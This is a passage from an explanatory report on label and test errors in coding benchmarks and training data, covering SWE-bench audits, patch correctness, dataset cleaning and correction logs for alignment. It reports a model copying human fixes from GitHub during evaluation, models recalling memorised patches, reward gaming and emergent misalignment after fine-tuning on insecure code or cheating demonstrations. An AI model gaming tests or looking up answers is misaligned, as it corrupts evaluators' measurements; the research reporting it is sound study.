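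The tests for a task from the algebra library SymPy are too broad for the bug a user reported. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find whole numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The user reported that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` missed the answer 0, which is correct because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. To fix this, a programmer only has to include 0 whenever *p* divides *a* exactly.

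The programmer's pull request resolved this issue and two others, and its summary mentions new support for non-prime values of *p*. The benchmark task describes only the missing zero, but its tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often made the requested repair but failed the tests for the other two issues. This tangled change distorts the grading as well as the record of the fix.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks with unfair tests are likely to be overrepresented among those that a capable model keeps failing, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks found in the audit would make up about 16% of the full 500. The true rate is probably higher, because the audit did not cover those 362.

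Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many of the 500 tasks have overly strict tests. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and for 117 tasks (23%), both judged that some reasonable repair would fail the tests. One of these tasks is to stop a date form in the web framework Django from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", which the task description does not mention.

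Among tasks that people had already assessed, the pair of models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the models may do worse on borderline ones.

Aggarwal and Hu also had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then regraded patches from 30 leading systems. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, 61% passed after the change. Some of these are probably wrong, because looser tests also accept more incorrect patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, the typical system would be credited with 45 more tasks, raising its score by 9 percentage points.

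### The recommended replacement

In February, OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks with a public set of 731. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best scores on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

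This time an automated filter screened all 731 tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1% of the 731). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Unlike the February figure, this is a rate for the whole public set, although it assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound.

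OpenAI explains that people write issues and pull requests to collaborate, often over a long discussion, so the description, code and tests don't always match. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks in either audit, which limits how well other researchers can check its verdicts.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. Together these are 66% of the set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the team changed only the grading files, for example to stop a script from running the entire project's tests when it needed only a few.

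When a test required something that the instructions left out, the team usually added it to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then wrote a solution from the new text, and the team kept the edit only if that solution passed. One task asked for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The test required the name "Sample", but the instructions did not say to remove ".app" from "Sample.app". No system had solved the task in the team's earlier runs. After the team added that detail, all five systems it tried succeeded.

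The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The benchmark had therefore caused many of the earlier failures, although memorisation may also have raised the score, because the public fixes are older than the models.

Benchmarks that don't use old fixes can also have vague tasks. *TestJack* (2026) found unstated requirements in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, whose creators wrote and reviewed the instructions themselves. Using historical fixes makes the problem more likely, because the person who wrote the issue did not know what the tests would check.

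### Gold patches that models remember

SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, so models may have been trained on them. In its February audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some gold patches or task descriptions in detail. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports signs of such leakage on more than 65% of the Verified tasks for each model tested. On more than 18% of the tasks, each model could recall parts of the patch or tests.

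Remembering training data is especially useful when the tests unfairly require details that the issue doesn't specify. One Django task requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning mentioned that Django had added the setting around version 4.1. A model that had never seen Django's release notes would have had to guess the name.

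Models can also look up the fix during the test. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the human solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

### Tests that accept wrong repairs

The same benchmarks also pass patches that do not work. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three AI systems. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

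They then built a tool called PatchDiff to look for wrong patches that even the full set of tests would miss. PatchDiff gives a language model the AI system's patch and the human one, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%), so these patches behave differently from the human fix in at least one situation.

A difference from the human patch doesn't prove that the AI system's patch is wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 (66%) because the issues did not specify what the program should do. For example, one issue reported a crash when a program saved a chart to a file. Both patches stopped the crash, but after reloading the chart, only the human version still had access to the chart's drawing area, and nobody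 had specified whether it should.

From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the systems' scores by about 6 percentage points. That estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, and if all of them were, the share would be about 31%. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from incomplete task descriptions, and more tests written to match the human fix would not remove it.

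*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests more aggressively. A language model first wrote tests for code near the human fix that the existing tests did not cover. It then wrote plausible but faulty patches that passed every test so far, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously accepted patches from 30 leading systems. The top system dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

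In one Django task, the program has to pass a database password to another program as text. The human fix converts the password to text first, but the original test only tried a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses a password stored as a number, and all 25 patches fail it.

The new tests can also be too strict, because the language model saw the human fix while writing them. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the added tests demanded details specific to that fix. They corrected these before calculating the main results. They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes, this is the share of tasks that had a bad new test. Nobody has measured the share of good patches that the tests rejected.

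Even after correction, those 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. Leaving them out lowers the share of rejected patches from 19.8% to 15.2%. Some of the remaining rejections may also concern behaviour that the issue did not specify, as did most of the differences that Wang and colleagues inspected.

Unfair tests lower a system's score and weak tests raise it, but the two errors may not cancel out. The 30 systems that Yu and colleagues studied averaged about 74%, which fell to 59% under the stronger tests. Based on the typical gain that Aggarwal and Hu found, loosening the strict tests could raise a score of 74% to about 83%. Both figures are extremes, but the 24-percentage-point range between them is much wider than the differences companies advertise between leading systems. Even if the errors balanced out overall, a model in training would still receive the wrong reward for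 each misgraded patch.

### Asking the maintainers again

Open-source projects also require more than passing the tests. Their maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

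METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The review also included 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. For each patch, they decided whether they would accept it or request changes.

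They accepted 68% of the human patches. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

| | Average gap between the tests' pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 34.9 percentage points |
| Adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 percentage points |

The two gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and 23% were accepted by the maintainers. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 34%, 24 points below the test pass rate. METR concludes that even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke different code or did not fix the issue.

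METR cautions that the study does not compare people and AI on equal terms, because the models had one attempt at each issue, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. The gap seemed to be growing by 9.6 percentage points a year, but METR considers the evidence for this weak. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 points and was not statistically significant.

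The review conditions were also artificial. The maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their code.

The baseline acceptance rate comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone could put the true rate between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. Even 16 points is a substantial gap, but METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

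METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 such patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. This result seems to conflict with the audits that found many unfair tests, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and a maintainer may reject a patch for its style even if it failed the tests unfairly. If maintainers would accept many of the patches that fail the tests, the real gap is smaller.

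### What one approval is worth

All 47 human patches pass the benchmark's tests because the tests came with them. A model that reproduced these patches word for word would therefore score 100% on the tests but 68% with METR's maintainers.

The maintainers rejected a third of the merged human patches, but those patches were not necessarily mistakes. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small problems. The projects' standards may also have changed since the patches were merged. METR selected only patches that had already been approved once, so the sample included any borderline patches that a lenient reviewer had happened to approve. It left out patches that the projects had originally turned down, some of which the maintainers might have accepted.

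The result shows that a past approval is a poor substitute for another qualified reviewer's verdict. Suppose a builder labels all 47 patches "acceptable" because the projects merged them, then uses those labels to grade an AI reviewer. If the AI reviewer agreed with METR's maintainers about every patch, the builder would mark 15 of the AI's 47 answers wrong. Training a model on the same labels would teach it to approve patches that a second maintainer would send back.

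The merge record shows that the project was willing to use the code, and the tests show that the code handled the cases somebody thought to check. Neither shows that the patch was the best fix or the only acceptable one. Anyone who wants to grade quality needs several reviewers for each patch, and should record objections to what the code does separately from objections to its style.

Some benchmark builders now ask maintainers to write the grading criteria directly. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, uses such criteria to judge whether a patch is fit to merge and gives no credit to a patch that fails an essential one. The best model scored 45.5%. To interpret that score, readers also need to know how merged human patches score under the same criteria, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the merged human patches they reviewed.

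## What label errors do to a model, and what cleaning recovers

Label errors in training data change the model itself, unlike errors in a benchmark, which distort its score. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Random errors

Suppose people prefer the invoice function with an ownership check to the one without it 90% of the time. A software fault then swaps the two versions in 20% of the preference pairs, at random. If *p* is the true preference and ε is the share of swapped pairs, the share of pairs that favour the check is

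(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2ε)*p* + ε

With *p* = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.74. The preference is weaker but is still in the right direction, as it is whenever ε is below one half. In the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO uses, the gap between the two versions' scores shrinks from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

A builder who knows ε can reverse the calculation: (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.9. The division magnifies sampling error, so estimating *p* to the same precision takes about six times as many pairs as with clean data. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares training methods designed for such errors by flipping 20% or 40% of the pairs.

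Rewards follow the same rule. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers a test that passes a share ρ⁺ of bad answers and fails a share ρ⁻ of good ones. The average reward is 1 − ρ⁻ for a good answer and ρ⁺ for a bad one, so the gap the model learns from is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If a test passes 10% of bad patches and fails 20% of good ones, the model still learns to write good patches, but the signal is 70% as strong as a perfect test would give.

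### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose the shop's programmers usually add a comment when they fix something. In 100 preference pairs, the corrected version has gained a comment in 70 and lost one in 5. The version with the comment is therefore preferred in 93% of the 75 pairs that differ in this way. A model trained on these pairs can learn to rate code higher for having comments, even if every label is right.

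More data does not help. With 100 pairs, sampling error alone would put the figure anywhere from 85% to 97%. With 10,000 pairs, the range narrows to about 93% to 94%, so the model has stronger evidence for the wrong lesson. Reinforcement learning can then make matters worse. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. For example, if the reward favours comments, the model can add one to every patch.

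*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested two kinds of error in people's preferences between chatbot answers, flipping random pairs in one test and pairs chosen by length in the other, so that the flipped labels favored shorter answers. When 20% or more were flipped by length, Dr.DPO, a method built to withstand noisy preferences, did worse than ordinary DPO, which shows that a correction that assumes the wrong kind of error can be worse than none. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of the pair, but this works only if the developer supplies the relevant features.

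### Small errors that an average hides

A systematic error can do serious harm without affecting a model's overall score. In *Bogus Bugs, Duplicates, and Revealing Comments*, Prenner and Robbes (2025) found that at least 6.4% of the one-line "bug fixes" in one large dataset and 7.7% in another only changed debugging code, for example by deleting a line that prints a message. They trained one repair model on all the data and another after removing these records with a simple keyword filter.

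To test whether the bogus fixes distracted the model, the researchers needed real bugs with a debugging line nearby. They swapped the "before" and "after" versions in some of the bogus records and trained a separate model on them to insert such lines into other code. They counted a repair only if it matched the human fix exactly.

| Test bugs | Repaired on first attempt, all training data | Repaired on first attempt, filtered data |
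|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bugs | 7.4% | 7.1% |
| Bugs with an added debugging line | 4.1% | 7.6% |

The filter made almost no difference on ordinary bugs but nearly doubled the success rate when a debugging line was present. Prenner and Robbes inspected 35 cases in which only one of the models succeeded. In 25 of them, the model trained on all the data had deleted the debugging line and left the bug.

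Loose and colleagues found a similar contrast in models that recognise security fixes. They trained the same 80-billion-parameter model on each of their four collections, leaving out the test projects, and tested it on fixes with a CVE.

| Training collection | Commits before exclusions | F1 | Fixes missed when false alarms are limited to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++, fixes with a CVE | 35,399 | 0.70 | 81% |
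| Plus fixes from advisories and similar sources | 88,687 | 0.70 | 85% |
| Plus fixes found by automated tools | 96,021 | 0.68 | 90% |
| All languages | 183,106 | 0.73 | 80% |

The third collection had nearly three times as much data as the first, but the share of fixes found under the strict limit on false alarms fell from 19% to 10%, while F1 barely changed. The share probably fell because the added "fixes" included many harmless repairs, as the audit of the labels had shown. A model that gives harmless repairs high scores reaches the false-alarm limit after finding fewer real fixes. Performance recovered with the largest collection, which also added more fixes with a CVE.

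Wrong labels may not explain the whole decline. The test contained only fixes with a CVE, so training on genuine fixes of other kinds could also have made the model do worse on it. The researchers also split the projects into training and test data in only one way.

### Duplicates that inflate the score

The same fix can enter a dataset several times, through different branches, copied projects or overlapping catalogues. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, traced the effect of such duplicates on VulRepair, a model that repairs vulnerable functions. VulRepair's dataset merged Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which had collected many of the same commits. Of the 1,615 distinct test examples, 796 (49%) were also in the training data.

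Most of VulRepair's apparent skill came from remembering answers. Its developers reported that 44% of its repairs matched the human fix exactly. Yadav and Wilson trained it six times on the original data and got 40.4% on average. When they removed the training examples that also appeared in the test data, the score fell to 8.9%. When they removed those examples from the test data instead, which left more to train on, the score was 13.2%.

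They also read 68 of the remaining test examples, covering several dangerous types of flaw. Only 30 (44%) were accurate, which mainly meant that the function had the type of flaw on its label. Only 38 (56%) contained all the code needed to understand the flaw and its repair, and 21 (31%) met both conditions. These shares may not hold for the whole dataset, because they left out two of the most common types for lack of time.

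Additional data recovered some of the loss. VulRepair scored 10.3% after a further clean-up removed identical code with conflicting flaw types. Training it first on more than half a million ordinary bug fixes, with duplicates removed, raised its score to 18.7%.

### Untangling with a language model

A dataset builder can ask a language model which parts of a commit belong to the fix. In *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets*, Opu, Wang and Chowdhury (2025) gave GPT-4o a commit message and the diff of one function, and asked whether the change was part of a bug fix. The prompt contained one example of each answer and told the model to reason step by step. In one commit, the message described a bug fix, but the only change to the function was renaming a variable from `occurance` to `occ`. GPT-4o wrongly called this a bug fix when it answered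 immediately, but answered correctly when it reasoned first.

GPT-4o identified bug fixes among 1,764 labelled changes with an F1 score of 0.88. A small classifier trained on another model's numerical summaries of the same text reached 0.91. Without the commit message, the best score was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for calling every change a bug fix.

These scores probably overstate how well the method untangles commits. Only 307 of the 1,764 changes came from bug-fix commits that the researchers had sorted by hand. Another 730 were to the only function changed in a bug-fix commit, and 727 were to functions that had never been part of a bug-fix commit. In those two groups, the commit message alone is often enough to tell whether a change fixed a bug. It isn't enough in a tangled commit, where every changed function has the same message.

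Opu and colleagues then relabelled 49 projects. Faulty functions tend to be longer than sound ones, and relabelling raised the share of projects where this difference was large from 37% to 73%. They did not train a bug predictor on the new labels, so the study does not show whether the clean-up makes predictions more accurate. The clean-up requires a model query for every changed function in a tangled commit, and about one in eight of the model's answers was wrong in the test.

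Other tools divide the commit without first deciding which part is the fix. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) uses several language-model agents to group related changes. Its reported results are 44% better than the best earlier tool's on C# and 82% better on Java.

### Removing patches that the code cannot explain

Some genuine security fixes correct flaws that nobody could identify by reading the old code. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call these undecidable patches in *MONO*. In one, a programmer stopped a program from giving service accounts a made-up email address. The old line looked harmless, and only someone who knew how the accounts were supposed to work could have recognized it as a vulnerability.

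The Mono system starts with the patch, the commit message and any discussion in the pull request. A language model first rejects patches that are not security fixes. For the rest, a second model tries to trace the cause of the flaw. When it lacks information, it requests more code from the project, for up to eight rounds. Mono discards the case if the cause is still unclear.

Mono's first step rejected 31% of the 20,305 patches in MegaVul, a large vulnerability dataset. Three experts checked 500 of its decisions. All 350 patches it had accepted were security fixes, but so were 19 of the 150 it had rejected. At that rate, it threw away roughly 800 security fixes.

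The second step covered 5,573 CVEs and left 1,106 (19.85%) unresolved. The researchers read 100 of these, judged 84 undecidable, and attributed the other 16 to tool limits and other noise. They therefore estimate that 16.7% of the CVEs are undecidable (0.84 × 19.85%). Even among cases Mono resolved with high confidence, its explanation was wrong in 8 of 50.

The first step also found errors in datasets that others had already cleaned. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* describes how CleanVul's builders had a language model score each change from 0 to 4 for how likely it was to fix a vulnerability. Experts confirmed that 69 of 500 samples with the top score (14%) were not security fixes. In PrimeVul the figure was 107 of 500 (21%).

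Gao and colleagues report that Mono improves vulnerability detection by up to 15%, but this gain came from giving existing models the extra code Mono had gathered. They leave training on the cleaned data to future work.

### Starting from reverted commits

Another approach is to start with stronger evidence. When programmers revert a commit and explain that it broke something, they have identified the faulty change themselves. In *ReDef*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected such cases from 22 C and C++ projects. They kept a commit only if it changed a single function and a later message identified it as reverted. GPT-4o then judged three times whether the commit was reverted because of a defect, and they excluded it if any vote was doubtful.

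This reduced 6,257 candidates to 3,164 faulty changes. At least 1,270 of them were failed or incomplete fixes. Two researchers audited the labels on 100 of the faulty changes and found 92 correct, 5 ambiguous and 3 wrong. They did not report a similar audit of the 10,268 changes labelled clean.

The better labels, though mostly correct, did not produce a good detector. CodeBERT's best F1 score on this dataset was 0.40, while calling every change faulty would score about 0.38. The models still relied on superficial clues, since they did about as well when the researchers swapped the added and deleted lines, which can turn a fix back into the bug it fixed.

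### Dropping suspect examples during training

A builder can also find bad labels by checking which examples the model struggles to learn. During training, an example's loss measures how badly the model's answer fits the label. Models usually learn consistent examples first, so a wrong label tends to keep a high loss. *MANTRA* (Zhao, Fard and Wu, 2025) uses this pattern to clean data without experts or a second dataset. It trains a model for a few passes through the data, groups the examples by loss, and drops those that look mislabelled.

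They tested it on sorting commits by purpose, such as "bug" or "feature", after replacing up to 15% of the training labels at random. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Model | No added errors: ordinary training | No added errors: MANTRA | 15% errors: ordinary training | 15% errors: MANTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 69.4 | 67.9 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| CodeT5+ | 68.2 | 67.9 | 61.3 | 67.5 |
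| CodeLlama | 68.8 | 72.0 | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.5 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 58.7 | 61.1 | 44.8 | 52.3 |

With 15% errors, MANTRA clearly helped four of the five models. Without added errors, it made three of them worse, presumably because it dropped some good examples. The test had only 88 commits, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, all models improved on both tasks, but on code summarisation, the other task, CodeLlama scored lower with MANTRA at every error level.

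Random errors are also the easiest for this method to filter out. A model quickly learns a consistent mistake, such as deleting debugging lines, so those examples soon have a low loss and the method keeps them. It may also remove a correct but unusual fix because its loss stays high. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real-world noise as often systematic and ambiguous, so results from random errors are a poor guide to real correction logs.

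### Joining a fix to its follow-ups

A builder can repair the labels of incomplete fixes without discarding records by searching the repository's later history for follow-ups and treating the whole series as one fix. This gave the right labels in the XFS example. Nam and colleagues used a simpler check for their clean changes. They looked at up to five later commits to the same function and discarded the change if any of their messages contained words such as "revert" or "fix bug".

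Linking can correct only a modest share of the "safe" labels, because most fixes are complete. The builder also has to wait for follow-ups to appear, and someone has to read the later commits to tell which concern security.

### When the test has the same errors

Cleaning can improve a model without raising its score. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tried to predict which apps would disappear from Google's app store. Three automated detectors all flagged the same 7,598 of 870,514 labels as possibly wrong. Removing those apps from training, or reversing their labels, did not improve the model's AUC of about 0.79.

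Fewer than 1% of the labels were involved, so any gain would have been small. The 261,155 test apps also came from the same collection process as the training data and contained the same kinds of error. If 15% of test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 85%, and a model that has learned the errors can score higher.

The choice of test also affected the results of Zhang and Chen, who corrected vulnerability labels by running the code. When they tested models against corrected labels, retraining on corrected data raised F1 for four of five models on both Big-Vul and DiverseVul. But when the test left out the functions with rejected labels, most models did better on Big-Vul if they had been trained on the original labels. Much of the Big-Vul gain in the first test probably came from models no longer flagging functions that programmers had merely changed alongside the faulty one. A builder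 with few expert hours should therefore use them to correct the test set first.

### How many records to audit

An expert audit of a random sample does not clean the dataset, but it shows how much cleaning it needs. Two experts label each record independently and a third settles their disagreements. Suppose they audit 200 records and find 30 wrong labels, or 15%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about

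1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.049

The true error rate is therefore probably between 10% and 20%. In a dataset of 100,000 records, that means 10,000 to 20,000 wrong labels. The margin of error depends on how many records are audited and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

| Records audited | Margin if 15% are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.9 percentage points |
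| 200 | ±4.9 |
| 800 | ±2.5 |
| 4,900 | ±1.0 |

Two hundred records are enough to tell a dataset with 15% errors from one with 40%, but not to show that a cleaning method has reduced errors from 15% to 12%. If the experts find no errors in 200 records, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

A builder who suspects that one kind of record has more label errors should sample it more heavily. Loose and colleagues did this with fixes that had no CVE. A simple random sample of 200 would have included about 39 of them, and theirs had about 67. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the builder weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the dataset.

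The sampling margin accounts only for chance in which labels were selected. In the ReDef audit, one reviewer judged 94 of the 100 labels correct and the other 83, before they resolved their disagreements. That 11-point gap is about twice the sampling margin on the final figure of 92. The audit should therefore state how it defines a correct label and how often the experts disagreed.

### What filtering throws away

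Most of these methods raise accuracy by discarding records, and they are most likely to discard difficult fixes. ReDef contains only changes to a single function, and reverts of any kind make up only about 13% of the fix-related commits in its projects. Mono discards flaws that depend on unwritten rules or on how a program behaves when it runs. Among the 4,467 CVEs that Mono could explain, only 493 (11%) had a cause entirely within the changed function. A dataset limited to flaws understandable from one function would leave out the rest.

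Suppose a log holds 600 simple fixes and 400 complex ones, and a filter keeps 540 of the simple fixes but only 60 of the complex ones. Complex fixes fall from 40% of the data to 10%. A model that repairs half of the simple faults and a tenth of the complex ones would score 34% on the original mix and 46% on the filtered one, with no change in its ability.

The filtered data may still be better for training, because a model learns nothing useful from a wrong example of a complex fix. For testing, the builder needs complex fixes too, even if experts have to label them by hand. If the builder keeps the rejected records and the reason for each rejection, others can measure what the filter removed and recover good fixes when better tools are available.

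## Correction logs as data for aligning AI systems

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people want. Developers rely on people's judgements of what an assistant wrote, because an answer to a worried patient can't be tested the way a programmer can test whether `get_invoice` turns away the wrong customers. Existing corrections are a ready supply of such judgements.

### Wikipedia reverts as practice material

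Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used corrections this way in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), before chatbots were widespread. They called an assistant aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They wanted to train preference models, which score responses and can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Datasets of suitable human comparisons typically had only thousands or tens of thousands of pairs, so the researchers first trained the models on 5.8 million pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia's edit history.

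The Wikipedia pairs came from edits described in their comments as reverts of "suspected vandalism". Each pair contains an affected section before and after the revert, with the restored text labelled as better. Selecting edits by their comments should exclude most disputes about sources and style. However, a revert can also remove a good edit along with the vandalism. If the good edit was in another section, it becomes a separate pair with the wrong version labelled as better.

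After the extra stage of training on any of the three sources, large models needed fewer human comparisons to learn tasks such as choosing the better summary or judging whether an action was moral. With 500 comparisons, the mixture of all three sources clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000, the benefit was smaller. The researchers show the size of the benefit only in graphs.

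The researchers found that teaching the model to call text A good and text B bad, instead of teaching it that A was better than B, raised later accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons and 2 points with 5,000. They explain that a model that has learned one website's detailed ranking has to unlearn it before it can learn another.

The reverts therefore gave the model practice in telling good text from bad, and later data set the standard for the final task. Vandalism has little in common with a poor summary, so the gain is not evidence that Wikipedia editors' decisions show how an assistant should behave.

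### Corrections of deployed assistants

Developers can now collect corrections from people using their products. The type of log matters, as GitHub learned when training a model for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict a programmer's next change. GitHub first trained the model on diffs from its internal pull requests. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than an ordinary language model without that training.

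GitHub says pull requests were poor training data for its edit-suggestion models because they show the finished change but not the order of the edits that led to it, or the attempts the programmer abandoned. They also contain almost no examples where the right action was to leave the code alone. The company then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and found that a small, carefully selected set of edits produced better models than a larger, less selective one. The first model trained on these sessions outperformed the ordinary ones. According to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026), GitHub has since replaced it with a single model that also completes code and suggests edits further away.

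Cursor, which sells a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model, checks that it hasn't lost abilities and releases it. In a comparison between randomly assigned versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The paper gives no margins of error. Since the rewards also came from users' responses, the comparison probably measured something close to what the training had rewarded.

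Users of chatbots usually complain in words instead of rewriting the answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of users' messages as renewed requests that included feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth exchange, such requests made up 83% of messages.

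The researchers, mostly at Meta, used these messages to make preference pairs. They first replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on another company's model. Llama 3.1 8B then revised each new response in light of the user's complaint, and the revision became the preferred version. They discarded a revision if a reward model scored it below the unrevised one. Llama therefore wrote both responses in each pair, and the user contributed only the complaint, which was about ChatGPT's response.

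Even so, the models improved at following instructions and suiting individual users. In a separate test, simulated users pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong without giving the right answer. Training on revisions of those solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that trains the model, without preference pairs, towards the response it would have given if it had already seen the user's objection. The paper reports better alignment scores without a loss of other abilities.

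### When a narrow fault spreads

An assistant that learns from a bad correction may also start to behave badly in other ways. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, recounts how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to advocate harm to humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Later work produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

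False "safe" labels are also a worry here, because a model that imitates incomplete security fixes learns to write insecure code.

How much bad data it takes to cause broad misalignment is less clear. Epifano cites a 2025 study by Ouyang and colleagues in which at least half of the training answers had to be correct before GPT-4o recovered its performance in the subject. That threshold is for competence, and the threshold for misalignment could be different. In Epifano's main experiment, half of the training data was bad medical advice. At the highest estimate, about one in nine security fixes failed, and the programmers who made those mistakes were trying to help. Neither Ouyang's result nor Epifano's establishes that a log with this many honest errors would cause broad misalignment.

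Some kinds of bad examples have little effect on a model's behavior beyond similar tasks. When Epifano trained a model on demonstrations of cheating at tasks, it cheated much more on similar tasks, but at most 1.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.45% before training.

### Correcting bad examples or deleting them

Epifano compared deleting harmful training examples with keeping their questions and correcting the answers. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chat examples. In other versions of the data, he deleted or corrected a random tenth, quarter or half of the bad answers.

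Each trained model then answered each of 56 open questions 20 times. A language model judged the answers, and those that were coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned. The misalignment rates below are averages of three training runs, and the middle column is calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Treatment of the bad answers | Bad answers as a share of the data | Misaligned answers |
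|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| A tenth deleted | 47% | 28.4% |
| A tenth corrected | 45% | 24.8% |
| A quarter deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 38% | 19.5% |
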